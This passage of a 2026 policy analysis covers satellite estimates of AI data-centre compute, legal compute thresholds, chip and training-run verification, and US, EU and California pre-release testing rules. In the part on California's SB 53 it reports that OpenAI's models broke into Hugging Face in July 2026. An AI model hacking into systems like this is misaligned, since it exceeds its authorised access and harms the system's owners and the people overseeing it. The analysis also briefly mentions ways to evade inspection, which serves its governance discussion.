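Cottier and Bye then estimated the chips from Huawei's sales, assuming that four months pass between sale and use. Their estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together have the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The upper end is almost four times the lower end, so the site's computing capacity is much less certain than its power. As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have held about 11% of all the 910C chips that could have been in use by August, a share they consider plausible.

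The comparison that put Horinger at roughly 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity used the June figure for Colossus 2. With the October figure, the share falls to 5.5%. Horinger's share of IT power is higher, at nearly 14%, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. Comparing the sites by power alone would therefore make the Chinese site appear to have two and a half times its actual computing capacity.

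### What compute thresholds measure

Some laws use the amount of training compute to decide which models need extra safety measures. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10^26. Compute is a convenient first filter because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. In Europe, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold lacks the most advanced capabilities, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

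The European count includes computing used to produce synthetic training data and to do post-training. A developer has all the figures needed to calculate the total, but an outsider who studies satellite images of a site usually has estimates of only two of them, the number of chips and their peak speed.

Outside estimates of a cluster's size are enough to show what it could train. At the efficiency of the base example, Horinger's chips would need about 36 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, or between 20 and 80 days across the range of Epoch's estimate. Colossus 2 would need two days. Either site could therefore train a model above both thresholds within three months, despite the uncertainty in its estimated size. The estimates can't show whether either site has done so, because that depends on how its owner used the chips.

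A threshold based on cluster capacity would be easier to check with satellite evidence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required owners to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. Epoch estimates Horinger's capacity at 1.6 × 10^20, but the low end of its range is about 7 × 10^19, which is below the threshold. The order also counted only machines in one data centre joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and satellite images don't show how the buildings on a campus are connected.

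Training compute also becomes a worse guide to a model's ability as methods improve. At Epoch's estimated rate of algorithmic progress, developers could match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today with 10^25 FLOP in about two years. Ranking models by training compute would already put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below the older Grok 4.

### What a site's power can't show

Computers give off heat whether they are training a model or answering users' questions, so the vapour above Horinger shows that a building is in use but not what it is used for. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference, according to TechNode (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg learned this from people familiar with the plans. The finished building might look much the same if DeepSeek used it for training.

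A utility could get a better clue from the power swings of a large synchronous training run, but the batteries and filler work that smooth these swings also hide the pattern. A site's total power consumption is also hard to estimate from its capacity. Epoch AI expects average use to be 60% to 80% of the maximum.

Images don't show which company's model is on the chips, either. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX told investors that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Without that disclosure, an outsider might have assumed that all of Colossus 2 was being used for Grok. Even an outsider who knew how many chips a training run used, and for how many days, would need to know about the data, methods and post-training to judge how good the model was.

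### Checking the chips themselves

Yonadav Shavit set out an influential plan for inspections in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a Google DeepMind language model. It has three parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a record of the model parameters in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, with enough information about the data, settings and checkpoints to show how the run produced those parameters. An inspector can repeat parts of the run and compare the results.
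3. Governments track sales of advanced chips, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a hidden run used 1,000 of a cluster's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip from the run. Detecting the run this way assumes that each chip used in it had saved a record that the owner couldn't alter.

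Researchers have demonstrated parts of the transcript check on small models. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) caught a wide range of false transcripts. One of their tests uses the fact that a model briefly fits its recent training data especially well, so an inspector can check whether a checkpoint was trained on the data listed just before it in the transcript.

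Repeating a training run exactly is hard because different chips round numbers differently and the small differences grow. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) dealt with this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* by recording some of the rounding decisions. They got identical results on different types of Nvidia GPU, but their largest language model was GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Developers that already use deterministic training to find faulty machines would find it easier to make their runs repeatable.

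The records kept by chips are less advanced. Recent Nvidia chips can issue a signed report on their own software and settings, which customers already use to check rented machines. The report doesn't record which model a chip trained, and it is vulnerable to anyone who can open the server, as a cluster's owner always can. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used inexpensive equipment on a server's memory connections to extract secret keys and undermine such reports. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays. That could help to track exported chips, but not to find out what they do.

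Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that inspectors use several largely independent methods, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. They propose security features in the chips, separate devices that monitor network traffic and physical signals such as power use, and whistleblower programmes and other ways to learn from staff. Monitoring network traffic could help inspectors detect large training runs, which move far more data between groups of chips than inference normally does. A simple limit on traffic would be easier to evade, because with a method such as DiLoCo, two sites could share the base example over a connection with less than a hundredth of the capacity of one GPU's link at Meta.

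Checks on inference are closer to practical use. If a company declares that its chips are serving a particular model, an inspector can repeat a sample of the answers on trusted machines. *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that could reliably tell from a few hundred words of output whether a provider had secretly switched to a cheaper, less precise version of a model. Prime Intellect used a related method, TOPLOC, to train its 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 model in 2025 with help from computers it didn't control, though on a much smaller scale than a frontier cluster. Such checks can show that the declared work took place, but an inspector also has to account for the rest of the chips' time.

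Satellite images can help inspectors decide where to go. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one of several methods for monitoring future AI agreements. They are most useful for finding a very large site that a country has left off its list. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 MW. With GB200 processors, 100 MW of IT power could run about 116,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete the base example in about four months.

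## Do the rules on testing before release fit the pace of development?

The rules fit the pace of releases better than the pace of work inside the companies. Neither California nor Washington sets a minimum number of days for testing, and Europe has only a guideline. The US government can ask for a 30-day preview of a new model, which is longer than most outside testers get. A developer that starts early could run the preview alongside other work. But most duties begin when a model leaves the company, and by then the company's staff and AI agents may have been using it for weeks.

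| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice | US executive order | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Providers of models on the EU market that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Developers that volunteer, for models the National Security Agency (NSA) designates | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
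| What they must do | Publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise risk assessments | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Give the government access | Form a safety team, hire an auditor, set internal controls |
| When | By the day of release, plus a summary on internal use every three months | Before release and afterward | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | By December 31, 2026 or January 31, 2027 |
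| Who checks | State attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | European Commission's AI Office | NSA and other agencies | Auditors the companies hire |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the order | None |

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. The company decides which tests to run and for how long. By the day it releases a frontier model, it must publish a summary of the results and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that gave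 outside evaluators three days of access, or none, would comply if it reported this truthfully and had not promised more in its framework.

The threshold of 10^26 FLOP may exempt many current models. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, as Anthropic's chief science officer said, the duty to publish a report at release doesn't apply to them. But the law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so if Anthropic's figure leaves those out, some of these models may exceed the threshold. Anthropic voluntarily publishes system cards for models below the threshold.

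The law's first serious test was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the break-in did not meet the threshold for a report. The law treats loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Developers have 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those deadlines are fast enough, but the definition of an incident is too narrow.

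The maximum penalty is also small for the largest companies. At the rate Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, $1 million pays for about 13 minutes.

New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describe the same problem as an evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, and those that wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence by letting companies design their own precautions while the state checks their claims. (Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident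 reports.)

The pace of development is a good argument against writing a list of tests into law, since developers' models might pass all of them within a year. It is a much weaker argument against a right of access or a minimum testing period, because neither depends on what the models can do.

### Europe

The EU's AI Act requires any provider whose model poses systemic risk to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and to reduce the risks found. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could begin fining these providers in August 2026. The Commission can also demand access to a model to run its own evaluation, and can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

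The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, although the Act still applies to its models. Companies that sign agree to send the AI Office a report on each model, use outside evaluators in most cases, and run lighter tests at chosen points during development.

Most of the outside tests documented in 2026 were much shorter than the code's guideline of 20 business days. The companies may still have complied with the code, because the guideline allows exceptions and their own evaluators may have had longer. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion for a breach.

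*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation. These disagreements also leave companies with different duties in each place. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is above Europe's threshold but below California's, and in Washington it is covered only if it scores high enough on a classified test of hacking ability.

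### Washington, from June to December 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, told agencies to build the classified test within 60 days (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the NSA, the country's electronic intelligence agency, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get them. These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, can use the models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before the public gets access.

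The administration gives two reasons for this design. It credits America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and it considers advanced models a national security matter that agencies need to handle together. The order therefore rules out any mandatory licence or approval before release.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after the company had launched Claude Fable 5. Both were back on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

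An official confirmed on August 3 that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for it to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the large companies had read the rules but most open-source developers had not.

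The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce the main ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The US government has also asked to test new models before the UK AI Security Institute does. The institute did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. Conner lists sharing with foreign governments among the questions the unpublished framework leaves open. If the framework restricts such sharing, a rule meant to add one tester could exclude the British institute, which makes many of its findings public.

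On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The accord had no deadlines until the administration announced them on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, and each company will aim to hold a board-level review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish. Each company also hires its own auditor, and the auditors will start work before the standards they might audit against are due.

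The critics are right that the preview is less voluntary than the order suggests. A company that refuses it has to consider what happened to Anthropic, which lost 19 days of sales of its best models after customers had begun using them. A preview that overlaps with other work would cost much less. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, also describes the arrangement as voluntary in form but backed by substantial institutions.

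"Licensing" isn't quite the right word either, because a licensing system normally has published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal, and the public has seen none of these. Companies may therefore face the same pressure as under a licensing system without having these protections. But the June withdrawals are weak evidence of how agencies use the framework now, because they came seven weeks before it was finished.

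### Would a 30-day preview delay a release?

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research's test of GPT-6 Astra | 3 days |
| METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 business days |
| From Claude Mythos 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 | About 3 weeks |
| Evaluators' access under the European code | At least 20 business days |
| US government preview | Up to 30 days |
| From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 to 3 months |
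| California's summaries on internal use | Every 3 months |
| From Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 months |

The preview is ten times as long as Apollo's test of Astra, and longer than the gap between two of Anthropic's releases. Even so, it delays a release only if it outlasts the work that the developer still has to do:

> delay = length of the preview − days from first testable version to planned release

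A 30-day government preview delays a release only if it starts less than 30 days before the planned date. METR dated its findings on an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 to 47 days before release. If the government had received that snapshot on the same day, the preview would have ended 17 days before release. xAI released Grok 3 about six weeks after pre-training. If it had needed the first two weeks to produce a testable version, the preview would have delayed the launch by about two days. Apollo got its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 12 days before release. If Anthropic had nothing testable before that, the delay would have been 18 days.

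Giving trusted partners early access lengthens the lead time, because the 30 days end when partners get the model. If partners then have it for two weeks, the government needs it 44 days before the public release. On that schedule, Mythos 5.2 would still have been on time, but Opus 4.6 would have been more than a month late. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow time for the preview.

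Agencies can do much of the preview while other work continues, because the order is about hacking ability, which they can start to measure on an early checkpoint. They would still need a short second test if later training made the model much stronger.

A fixed preview also doesn't make releases less frequent, because reviews can overlap. If a developer releases a model every three weeks, two of its models will sometimes be in review at once. The government would need enough staff to keep up. If five companies each released a covered model every two months, it would be testing two or three models at a time on average.

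A 30-day preview seems manageable for most planned releases, but 30 days is a maximum, so the government could get less time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), important models could also escape review if developers decline to take part or the NSA defines "covered" narrowly. The preview also ends before release to partners, while the company can use the model internally from the first day.

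### A right of access, and who should have it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which ones meet it, so nobody outside the agency could catch a mistake. It proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres work under long-term government contracts that restrict other work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. The paper also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners.

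The centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, which makes this one of the quicker proposals to carry out. But if an assessor took the 20 business days that Europe considers appropriate, the agencies would have only about two of the 30 days left, unless both worked at the same time. The centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government, since they would work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch technical errors but might be slow to criticise the NSA publicly.

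AB 1, a California bill introduced on December 7, 2026, would have "embedded evaluators" work inside frontier developers, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. It would also lower California's threshold to 10^25 FLOP and strengthen enforcement. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects lawmakers to fix some technical problems first.

Embedded evaluators could fix the biggest weakness of short tests, because they would already know the company's systems when a new model arrived. They could also see internal records that outsiders with ordinary access to the model never get. The main risk is that they lose their independence from the company. A legal right to stay and to report would help, since evaluators today need the developer's goodwill to be invited back.

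An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Another bill, SB 813, would let the state recognise private verification organisations. AI safety groups support it and technology trade associations oppose it, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Johnson's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

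Yearly audits are too slow for judging models that developers replace within months. Auditors can still establish whether a company followed its own framework, kept honest records and reported its incidents. The White House accord's auditors could be useful for this if they publish their findings and the companies can't choose what the auditors see.

### Reviews by calendar, and rules for internal use

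Another option is to review companies at set times, as METR did with four of them in early 2026. SB 53 already includes something similar in its quarterly summaries on internal use, though these are confidential and a company can propose another reasonable schedule. The European code also calls for updated reports on a company's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

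Even three months between reviews is longer than OpenAI took to replace GPT-6 Astra. A fixed review schedule should therefore include a trigger, such as a large jump in a model's test scores, for holding the next review early.

The most direct way to close the gap is to require tests before internal use. On November 18, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. His recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI systems to design their successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

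The emergency power would address a criticism in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 gives the authorities no way to respond quickly to an imminent catastrophe. The June withdrawals suggest that Washington can already act quickly, but the tool it used was designed for exports, and there is no published standard for using it on AI models.

SB 27, introduced on the same day as AB 1, goes furthest. It would make developers wait before using a new model for AI research and cap the share of their computing they use for that research. It could also lead to limits on how fast capabilities advance. White describes it in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* as one of a group of bills for the session that begins in earnest on January 4, 2027. Mowshowitz also endorses it, although he would have considered such a bill too risky a year earlier.

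The wait is easier to defend than the cap. It gives evaluators time with a model before that model can affect the next one, and developers can keep doing research with older models. A cap on a share of computing would be harder to enforce because the state would have to decide which experiments count as AI research. It could also discourage safety work that resembles capabilities work.

### Cost, secrecy, security and lost lead

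Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took roughly half a person-year. Even at $500,000 a year per person, the labor would cost less than $300,000, excluding computing. A shortage of people who can do such work is a more serious limit. The cost would be a greater burden for smaller developers, which is a reason to keep California's revenue threshold.

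Companies have a better case on secrecy. Evaluators working inside a developer would see training methods that rivals would pay a lot for, and publishing a hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who has to take part, how long a review lasts and how to challenge a decision. The administration's stated reasons for the order don't explain why those rules need to be secret.

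The security risk grows with the number of places that hold sensitive material. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems that hold model details and cyber threat data could become a target. Keeping the model on the developer's own servers, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, would reduce that risk.

Developers' strongest objection is that they could lose their lead. A rule that binds all the leading American companies equally does little to change their order, while a promise by one company could set that company back. But the rule gives foreign rivals time to catch up, especially if it also delays internal use, because new models speed up research. The lead lost is still no greater than the length of the wait. If developers had to wait 30 days before using a new model for research, they would lose at most 30 days each time, and less if they kept working with the previous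 model.
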